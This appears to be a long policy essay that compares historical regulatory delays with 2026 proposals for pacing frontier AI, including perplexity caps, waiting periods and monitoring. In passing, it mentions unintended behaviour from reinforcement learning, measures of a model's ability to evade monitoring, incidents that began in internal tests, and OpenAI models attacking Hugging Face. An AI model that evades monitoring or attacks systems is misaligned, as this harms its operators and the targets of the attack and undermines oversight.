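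perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model is given "The mill" and must predict the rest of "The mill closed at six". It gives "closed" a probability of 25%, and "at" and "six" 50% each. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.69. They average 0.92, which gives a perplexity of about 2.5. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about 2.5 equally likely words. A better model that gives all three words 50% has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Real tests use far more text and count tokens instead of whole words.

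Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that learning to predict text produces most of a model's intelligence, and that other techniques mainly use it. Perplexity would therefore give companies a common measure of underlying progress. He also published OpenAI's own scores, which competitors can now see. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

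Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, built on this in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's outline. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where that limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

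### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea of shared measures but doubts that perplexity alone can support a limit. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

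*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reports two examples in which perplexity doesn't match Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity but score 127 and 142.5 on that measure. GPT-4.5 has a lower perplexity than o3 but scores only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on how low perplexity could go would have stopped the weaker model first.

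Kaplan also warns that companies could cheat with almost no sacrifice by changing how they train a model so that its perplexity looks worse while its abilities stay the same. A cap could also push them to spend more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

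His first objection is the best supported. The capability scores are Anthropic's own, but Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found a similar pattern using the public Epoch index. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, scores at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as frontier scores. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially once a cap gives companies a reason to focus on reinforcement learning.

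Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring seems closest to what OpenAI wants its first limit to depend on. But more measures give companies more to argue about when a model passes one and fails another.

### How much oversight fits into 90 days

| | Employees' letter | Amodei's plan | OpenAI's limits |
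|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the wait | Not specified | A company finishes a significantly more capable model | A model reaches an agreed limit |
| Who decides | Left open; the US government would help build the tools | Congress sets the rule; government or licensed testers can block a model | Developers agree on the limits; no checker named |
| What happens during it | Not specified | Testing and safety work, but no use of the model to improve its successor | The developer shows that its safeguards are adequate |
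| When it ends | Not specified | After 60 to 90 days, though testers could still block the model | When the developer has shown this |
| Lag it could cover | Parts of the decision and enforcement lags, through preparation | Recognition, and decision if testers can already block models | Potentially all four, if somebody enforced it |

Amodei's proposed 90-day wait is long enough for some evaluations. METR reported in October 2026 that two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. But the report came out three months after the date it described, so a 90-day wait starting then would have ended just before publication. Evaluators would have to tell officials about serious problems before writing them up.

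An emergency order fits easily within a 90-day wait. The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after its release and lifted the order 18 days later. Statutes take much longer. The EU took three years and three months to pass the AI Act, about thirteen times the 90-day wait, and eight months to pass the Digital Omnibus, which mostly changed the Act's dates and details. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

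Waiting therefore helps mainly if Congress has already given someone the power to act on what testers find. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had asked for authority to block the deployment of dangerous models, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. The November plan extends this to training inside the company, where several of the 2026 incidents began.

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI bills have largely stalled, but that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders want a law. The White House could still resist it. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes the response outside Anthropic to CEO Dario Amodei's proposals as chilly.

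### Regulatory capture

The Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A company can profit from strict rules if its smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Anthropic had obvious commercial interests at stake. One of its earlier calls for a pause came days after it confidentially filed to go public, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

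In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation and agrees that the commercial race is dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself while Anthropic is winning.

The plan partly answers the concern that it favors Anthropic. It would give public authorities powers over Anthropic and exempt companies far from the frontier. Delaying models that advance the frontier would also set back the leading developer most, because its rivals could catch up in the meantime. Some large British mill owners wanted factory laws out of self-interest, to restrain smaller competitors, but those laws still shortened children's working days.

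Companies' self-interest could do more harm in the technical details of a slowdown. A limit on perplexity would barely affect a company that gets most of its progress from reinforcement learning, but it might stop one that relies on larger pretraining runs. This is a good reason for a public body to choose the measures, with companies advising but having no veto.

### Competition, at home and with China

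Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why voluntary slowdowns are fragile. Each company may prefer that everybody slow down, but does better by continuing whether or not the others stop. OpenAI paused some of its own work in 2026 and complained that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. A federal law would largely solve this problem among American companies, and could also permit agreements between them that might otherwise be illegal.

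A US waiting period for new models would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If a company trained two much stronger models a year and each wait delayed the next model by its full length, the company would lose four to six months a year. At that rate, the lead would last between one and three years if Chinese developers did not slow down. Amodei proposes tightening export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety. The controls might preserve some of the lead, but how much is uncertain.

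In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America could manage alone. It would therefore have America pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and try hard to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed, America would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

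The case for a short delay in the United States is strongest if a few months of testing can find problems that developers can fix. If researchers need a decade to learn how to control superintelligent AI, a 90-day delay for each model will not be enough, and an agreement with China becomes much more important.

### Checking compliance

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not whether its engineers are using an unreleased model to improve the next one. Amodei relies on embedded evaluators to check this. They could inspect computing records and talk to staff, but they would depend on what the company records. When METR began testing OpenAI's monitoring, the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all, so even a company acting in good faith might not have known whether it had broken such a rule.

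OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models. That makes compliance within one company easier to check, but no evaluator has comparable access to laboratories in both America and China. A treaty might have to start with something easier to observe, such as large data centres, but inspectors could learn little from those about which model wrote a piece of code.

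### Delayed benefits

Delay is a personal matter for Amodei because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a slowdown of 12 to 18 months could lead to many deaths.

The waiting period is narrower than a general pause. Hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models, and companies could still apply a new model to medicine. The drawback comes later, when the next model arrives months after it otherwise would have. Anthropic has gone further by pausing general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, which delays benefits immediately.

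Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that slowing AI development can make it faster overall: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A disaster could lead governments to shut down useful research for much longer than a 90-day wait. But nobody knows how likely such a shutdown is, or whether a wait would prevent it, so this argument cannot show that pacing would bring cures sooner.

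### US–China talks and the Manchester Compact

The United States and China have begun talking about AI but have not agreed to slow its development. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. If both sides use the channel promptly, it could shorten the time it takes to recognize an accident that crosses borders.

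Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

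Britain wants to bring in more countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which his government will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). The G20 includes America and China, so the compact could reach the countries that matter most, but any member could weaken the text.

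Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). That order could lengthen Britain's decision lag. A parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September, but ministers may now wait for an agreement that other governments have not begun to sign.

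## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The time spans in these cases range from the 90 minutes Anthropic had to obey the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 to the 68 years New York took to officially find that its accident law was failing injured workers.

| Case | Recognition | Decision | Enforcement | Correction | Main harm | Could it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
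| British mill children | 13 years | 18 years | 33 years | 13 years | Exhaustion, night work, lost schooling | No |
| American railway couplers | 60 years | 3 years | 7 years | Under 1 year | Deaths and lost hands | No |
| Accident compensation, New York | 68 years | Months | 7 months | 2 years 9 months | Poverty after an accident | Partly, with money |
| Czech shareholders | 3 years | Months | 2 years | Same 2 years | Looted companies | Rarely |
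| Russian privatisation | 2 years | 17 months | Over 3 years | No general reversal | Public assets sold cheaply to insiders | Hardly, after September 1996 |
| Swaps | 4 years 9 months | 12 years 9 months | 2 years 8 months | 1 year 10 months | AIG's failure | Partly, with an emergency loan |
| Trading halts | 12 days | 23 days | 1 week | 2 years 6 months | Absurd share prices | Mostly, by cancelling trades |
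| Chinese imports | 9 years | None; programme already existed | Months or years per worker | 8 years | Lost earnings and careers | Partly |
| Pandemic layoffs | Under 2 weeks | 1 day | 25 days for the main supplement | 7 months | Lost income, then fraud | Income mostly, stolen money rarely |
| AI and jobs | Over 3½ years, no official finding | No federal programme | Not begun | Not begun | Lost jobs, scale unknown | Partly |
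| *Times v. OpenAI* | Nearly 3 years, no finding | Not reached | Not begun | Not begun | Alleged unpaid use of articles | Yes, with money |
| EU, high-risk uses | Complete by 2021 | 3 years 3 months | At least 3 years 4 months | 15 months | Unfair decisions on jobs and loans | Partly |
| EU, general-purpose models | 7 months | 14 months | 2 years | Open | Cyberattacks, loss of control | Possibly not |
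| California's SB 53 | 2 years 7 months | 3 months | 3 months | Reviews start in 2027 | Catastrophic accidents or misuse | Possibly not |
| Order against Fable 5 | 3 days | Same day | 90 minutes | 18 days | Possible cyberattacks | Often not |

Long lags were not always harmful. American railways operated for 60 years before the government published accident statistics, but no automatic coupler worked on long freight trains until the late 1880s, so Congress could not have required one much sooner. The Czech lags were much shorter, but the worst of the looting was over before they ended.

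### Which delays did the most damage

The ranking below depends first on how badly the harm affected each person. Death and injury rank highest, followed by lost childhood and schooling, lost livelihoods, and lost savings or public money. Among harms of similar gravity, irreversible ones rank higher. The ranking counts only harm that faster oversight could plausibly have prevented, which excludes most of the harm from the 2008 financial crisis.

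| Rank | Failure | Most damaging lag | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deaths of American trainmen | Recognition | British railways were already twice as safe when the first American figures came out |
| 2 | Mill children | Enforcement | Parliament relied on magistrates for three decades before it paid for inspectors |
| 3 | Families of injured American workers | Recognition | Private settlements hid the scale of the problem |
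| 4 | Workers displaced by Chinese imports | Enforcement | Help existed but reached few people, often late |
| 5 | Russian privatisation | Correction | The new owners became strong enough to keep what they had bought |
| 6 | Swaps | Decision | Congress exempted the market in 2000 and changed course only after AIG's rescue |
| 7 | Czech shareholders | Recognition | The government dismissed criticism while insiders emptied companies |
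| 8 | Pandemic benefits | Enforcement for households, correction for taxpayers | Old computers delayed payments, and Congress was slow to require documents |
| 9 | Flash crash | None | Exchanges cancelled the worst trades |

The order is debatable. The mill children might come first if the number of people affected counted for more, since tens of thousands of them worked at any one time. Russia would come first if a stricter regulator could have prevented the deaths that researchers have linked to fast privatisation, but that seems unlikely.

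It is too early to rank the AI cases because the worst harms that officials fear have not happened. The most important stage also differs from case to case. The copyright cases are waiting for a finding, and Europe's high-risk rules are waiting for standards and authorities. For American frontier models, the weak point is recognition, because several of the most serious incidents of 2026 began in internal tests that no public body could observe.

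### Why some responses were faster

Governments did not always respond quickly, even when the victims were visible. Anybody in a mill town could see the children going to work, and Manchester's magistrates objected to their hours half a century before Parliament appointed factory inspectors. Officials recognized problems much sooner when they received figures within days, as they did with unemployment claims and share prices.

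A disaster can speed up a decision. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act less than two years after AIG's rescue, and regulators introduced new trading halts five weeks after the flash crash. But most American states adopted workers' compensation without a particular disaster prompting them, and Congress exempted swaps from regulation two years after Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed.

Combustible dust is another counterexample. Fine particles of sugar, plastic or metal can explode when they hang in the air near a spark. After several fatal explosions, the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, urged the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, to write a rule. According to a 2012 statement to the Senate HELP Committee, sugar dust killed 14 workers at a refinery in Georgia two years after the board's recommendation,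 and iron dust killed five more people elsewhere three years after that. Nearly six years after the recommendation, OSHA was still working on the rule.

The fastest responses relied on powers that officials already had. Congress could add money to existing unemployment benefits, the SEC could approve trading halts, and the Commerce Department could send an export letter. But a power is of little use if the conditions for using it are too strict. OSHA may issue an emergency standard if it proves that workers face grave danger and that the standard is necessary, and it must replace that standard with a permanent one within six months. *Workplace Safety and Health* (Moran, 2012), Government Accountability Office (GAO) testimony to senators, reports that OSHA had not used this power since 1983.

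A broad duty has worked better. American employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards even where no specific standard exists. OSHA therefore didn't need a rule about crowds when it used that duty in 2009 against a large retailer after a holiday crowd crushed a worker to death, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). A similar duty on AI developers could cover dangers that lawmakers had not foreseen, though developers would know less about what the law required of them.

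Enforcement staff mattered most in the mills, where the arrival of four inspectors ended three decades of neglect. Staff also help with the stages before enforcement. Moran notes that federal mine inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, and that their knowledge helps their agency write rules. AIG fits this pattern less well, because state regulators were already supervising its insurance subsidiaries, which still made heavy losses on mortgage investments.

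Court vetoes explain less of the delay than their fame suggests. *Ives* held up compulsory workers' compensation in New York for under three years, whereas the legislature had ignored the unions' bills for two decades. However, the threat of a veto can slow an agency before a judge reviews a rule. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on benzene because the agency had not shown a significant risk under the old limit. In 1992 an appeals court struck down limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once. Moran found that OSHA now does much more research to prepare for such challenges.

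The interests of powerful groups best explain the decision lags. Compensation laws spread once employers expected to gain from them, and swap dealers benefited from the exemption. But Poland's securities commission revoked a large brokerage's licence against the finance ministry's wishes, and the EU kept its enforcement powers over the biggest American AI developers while postponing duties for companies that sell recruitment software.

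None of the six explanations fits every case, and with so few cases, some of the matches may be coincidences. Different causes seem to matter at different stages. Good official figures shorten the recognition stage, powerful interests speed up or block decisions, and enforcement depends on staff and systems already in place. Correction is easiest when a rule is provisional, like the SEC's pilot trading halts, and hardest when the people who profit from a mistake can defend it.

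### How long ordinary rules take

Historians write more about famous failures than about problems that regulators solved in time, so these cases could make oversight look slower than it usually is. The GAO avoided that bias by examining all 58 significant safety and health standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010.

| Period | Standards completed | Average months from first announcement to final rule | Average months from proposal to final rule |
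|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 | 30 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 | 50 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 | 36 |
| 1981–2010 | 58 | 93 | 39 |

The fastest OSHA standard took 15 months and the slowest about 19 years. More than half of the average time passed before the agency published a proposal. Its staff had to visit workplaces industry by industry to establish that each standard was technically and economically feasible. Consulting small businesses took about eight months where the law required it. Priorities also changed. In the 1990s, for example, work on a rule about ergonomics (fitting tasks to workers' bodies) drew attention away from other standards.

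These figures mainly measure the decision lag, because the count begins when OSHA announces that it is working on a standard. They also leave out the rules that OSHA had not finished. It had been working on silica dust since 1997 and beryllium since 2000, and neither standard was ready in 2012. Including them would raise the average.

OSHA is unusually slow, however. It took about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department, according to The Washington Times (2012). That works out to about five years for an environmental rule and less than four for a transport rule.

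By that standard, the decision lags in the AI cases are ordinary or short. The EU passed the entire AI Act in three years and three months, and California passed SB 53 three months after its expert report. Even the swap market's wait of nearly 13 years is within OSHA's range. Picking famous cases has probably exaggerated the usual damage from delay more than the usual length of delay.

OSHA's oldest rules also show that rules adopted quickly can be slow to change. In its first two years, the agency could adopt existing industry and federal standards without the usual procedure. Four decades later, it had never changed the vast majority of them, despite large advances in machinery. The law did not require OSHA to review its standards, whereas the Clean Air Act sets dates by which environmental officials must review theirs.

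### False alarms

Acting early can also do harm, which a list of late responses cannot show. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged cases of a government regulating a risk that turned out not to exist. They accepted only four as real: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize called southern leaf corn blight. The harm was mainly economic, but the swine flu campaign also caused some deaths.

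About a third of the other alleged false alarms involved real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. In some of the rest, governments had never acted on the alarm. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms should not prevent justified precautions.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects to how an earlier version of the study judged whether a risk was real. That version sometimes accepted a risk as real because research had found a statistical association, or because regulators had made deliberately cautious assumptions. These criteria could hide false alarms by classifying non-existent dangers as real.

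The 88 cases were also complaints about regulation rather than a sample of regulations, so four out of 88 is not an error rate. Four is a minimum, because the definition excludes rules that dealt with a real danger but imposed far too great a burden, and it requires strong evidence of safety, which scientists can rarely provide. The study shows that critics' lists of needless regulation contain many mistakes, but it doesn't show how often the benefits of early regulation outweigh its burdens.

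### What waiting is worth

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies an idea from finance to AI laws. A company that postpones an investment keeps the right to make it later with better information, and this right, called a real option, has value. Regulators who wait can similarly find out where problems arise before they commit to a rule. Rinehart adds that they would not be idle in the meantime, since more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on AI.

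Suppose a food additive has a one in four chance of being dangerous, and a year of research would establish whether it is. Banning it now would make manufacturers spend £20 million on new equipment, which they could not recover if the regulator later lifted the ban. If the regulator waits for the research, manufacturers would have to spend that money only if the additive proves dangerous, but in that case it would also have done harm during the year.

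If a dangerous additive would do £40 million of harm in that year, waiting costs a quarter of £60 million on average, or £15 million, and is the better choice. If it would do £100 million of harm, waiting costs £30 million on average, and the regulator should act now. In general, waiting is cheaper when

p × h < (1 − p) × k

where *p* is the chance that the product is dangerous, *h* is the harm it would do during the wait and *k* is the unrecoverable cost of the rule.

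Option value can favour either regulating early or waiting. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises two classic treatments of the idea. Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping the ability to change course has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain. Dixit and Pindyck extended the logic in 1994 to investments whose timing can be chosen. Arrow and Fisher were writing about the environment, where the irreversible step is often the development. With AI, a bad law may be hard to reverse, but so may the release of a dangerous model whose weights anyone can copy.

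The 2026 textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* examines the same trade-off for climate policy. Waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. But with realistic figures, the danger of irreversible damage usually outweighs the value of waiting.

The formula also assumes that waiting produces an answer. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that calls for more evidence have delayed regulation before, as with tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They want the first AI rules to make companies and governments identify and study risks. Such rules cost little compared with a ban, so *k* is small, and they help regulators learn more while they wait.

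Oversight institutions may still be too slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticizes Amodei's earlier plan to start with transparency laws and add stricter ones later on these grounds. If powerful AI was only one or two years away, as he estimated, governments might not have time for the second step. Amodei has since proposed much stronger rules.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses a compromise between banning a technology and waiting to see what it does. In their model, people learn about a technology by using it more and by letting time pass. Wider use is risky because nobody can reverse it, while letting time pass delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others.

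Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps how far the company can expand the technology, then raises the cap if the news is good or holds it if the news is bad. A company that has seen worrying private evidence can always go slower, which also protects everyone else. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows. If the number of technology levels is finite, it is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

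The proof is stronger than the practical case. The model includes only one company and a regulator that can see how far the technology has gone and enforce the cap. With several developers in rival countries, the cap might only change who expands first. But the model gives a reason to prefer limits that respond to evidence over a fixed waiting period, which would stay the same whether a test result was alarming or reassuring.

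### What is harder and easier with AI

AI makes it riskier to wait, because a model can become much more capable while officials study it. A single defect can also cause harm more widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a small number of models underpin applications in many industries and countries. A flaw in a popular model can affect hospitals and banks on the same day, whereas a badly guarded machine in a Lancashire mill could injure only the people who worked there.

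Responsibility is also harder to trace. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* describes how the company that supplies a robot's model or computing platform may control what the robot can do, while injuries and job losses occur at someone else's warehouse. An inspector at the warehouse may have no authority over the supplier.

The most serious difference may be that overseers of AI depend on company data. Factory inspectors could walk into a mill and count the children. According to Sarma and colleagues, the best leading indicator of rapid AI progress is the share of AI research that developers have automated, and only the developers can measure this well. Each company has reasons not to be the only one publishing the figure, since it could help competitors and invite regulation.

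Governments today also have permanent regulators, professional inspectors and emergency powers, which Parliament lacked in 1802. Officials can use payroll records and weekly benefit claims to detect some harms within days or months, whereas the first factory inspectors could not establish a child's age. These systems work best for familiar harms such as fraud, injury and unemployment, and are less useful when a model misbehaves inside a developer's test environment.

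### What AI has done for regulators so far

Officials can also use AI themselves. The best evidence for its value in inspection comes from *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023). OSHA had chosen some workplaces for inspection at random, so they could be compared fairly with workplaces it did not inspect. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

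The economists then used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. By targeting those workplaces, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did. Choosing the workplaces with the highest predicted number of injuries would have done nearly as well. These are estimates from past records, and employers might behave differently if they learned how the system chose which workplaces to inspect. But they suggest that a regulator short of inspectors could achieve much more with its existing staff.

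The British government tested two AI tools with officials who decide asylum claims. One summarised interview transcripts and the other searched for information about applicants' home countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared officials who had the tools with colleagues who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Country information search |
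|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Measured effect on decision quality | None | None |

Specialists checked every summary before officials used it and rejected 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The 23-minute saving does not include their time, so the net saving was smaller. Officials also recorded their own times, and the Home Office chose available teams rather than a representative group. According to a later parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the summary tool was not yet in operational use.

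Other claims are larger but less well tested. In June, Graham (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* that a Nuclear Regulatory Commission official said AI was taking months off licence reviews. Nobody has published an evaluation. The inspector general for veterans' services uses a chatbot to go through interview transcripts and other inspection data (Graham, 2026, *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*). In December, Davis (2026) reported in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that financial regulators are using AI to monitor traders' exposures and communications.

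The American government is also trying AI in rulemaking. The Transportation Department has planned to draft proposed rules with Google's Gemini, and other agencies are building tools to sort public comments, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). ProPublica reported that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

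Faster drafting would remove only part of the delay. If AI halved the 39 months between proposal and final rule, the average OSHA standard would still take more than six years. Most of the remaining time goes into collecting evidence. AI could help analyse that evidence, but collecting it may still require site visits.

Careless drafting could even make the process longer, because an agency that saved six months on a draft and then lost in court could have to start again. Agencies have to explain their decisions to judges, and *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes concern that AI will make this harder. Former officials warn that courts may overturn actions that relied on AI (SEJ, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, 2026).

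### Do institutions set the pace?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology will accelerate while human decision-making does not. They suggest that superintelligent AI advisers might help significantly, but that human thinking and institutional schedules would still slow decisions down. Learning by trial and error would be too slow for decisions that are hard to reverse.

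In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think the same slowness will hold back AI's effects. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but society to change only as fast as people and organisations do. For example, AI may discover promising drugs faster, but patients will still have to wait for clinical trials. Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control.

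They want to remove some obstacles. They ask how regulators could speed up drug trials and call for serious reform of existing institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to remove bureaucratic barriers to using advanced AI. The main disagreement is over whether slow institutions delay the dangers as well as the benefits.

When a hospital tests a diagnostic tool for two years, it protects patients if the tool is bad but delays the benefits if the tool is good. That testing doesn't stop criminals from using AI, though, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before any customer had adopted them.

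| What to watch | Would favour Kapoor and colleagues | Would favour MacAskill and Moorhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended research by AI | Experts keep finding it poor | Experts accept it and build on it |
| AI progress compared with resources | Progress slows when growth in chips and staff slows | Progress speeds up without faster growth in chips and staff |
| Time from discovery to use | New drugs and machines still take years | The time falls to months in several industries |
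| Source of serious harms | Mostly products in wide use | Unreleased models or a few malicious users |

Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence on the first point. They asked AI agents to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between such work and tasks whose results are easy to check. Their results are early, and the team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

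The chasm would not necessarily prevent AI from speeding up its own development. A computer can check the results of much of that work, such as whether a program runs faster or a model predicts text better. AI could improve those parts quickly while people still chose the research questions.

Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy is also weak evidence of slow progress inside AI companies. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a business that can install today's AI at an irreversible cost, run a small trial, or wait for something better. Waiting can be rational when the technology is improving fast. A bank might postpone a large AI project, for example, because next year's model may make this year's installation obsolete.

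An AI developer has fewer reasons to delay using AI. Its engineers understand the tools, can often use a new model before its release and do not need a customer's approval or a clinical trial. OpenAI increased the computing power it devotes to internal AI coding a hundredfold in six months, less time than many hospitals would need to buy software. Slow adoption by customers could eventually restrain developers by reducing the revenue that pays for their chips, but investors can cover the shortfall for years if they expect large profits later.

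Statistics on jobs and productivity could therefore look normal while research inside the companies was accelerating. Sarma and colleagues suggest more direct signs that should make governments revise their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.
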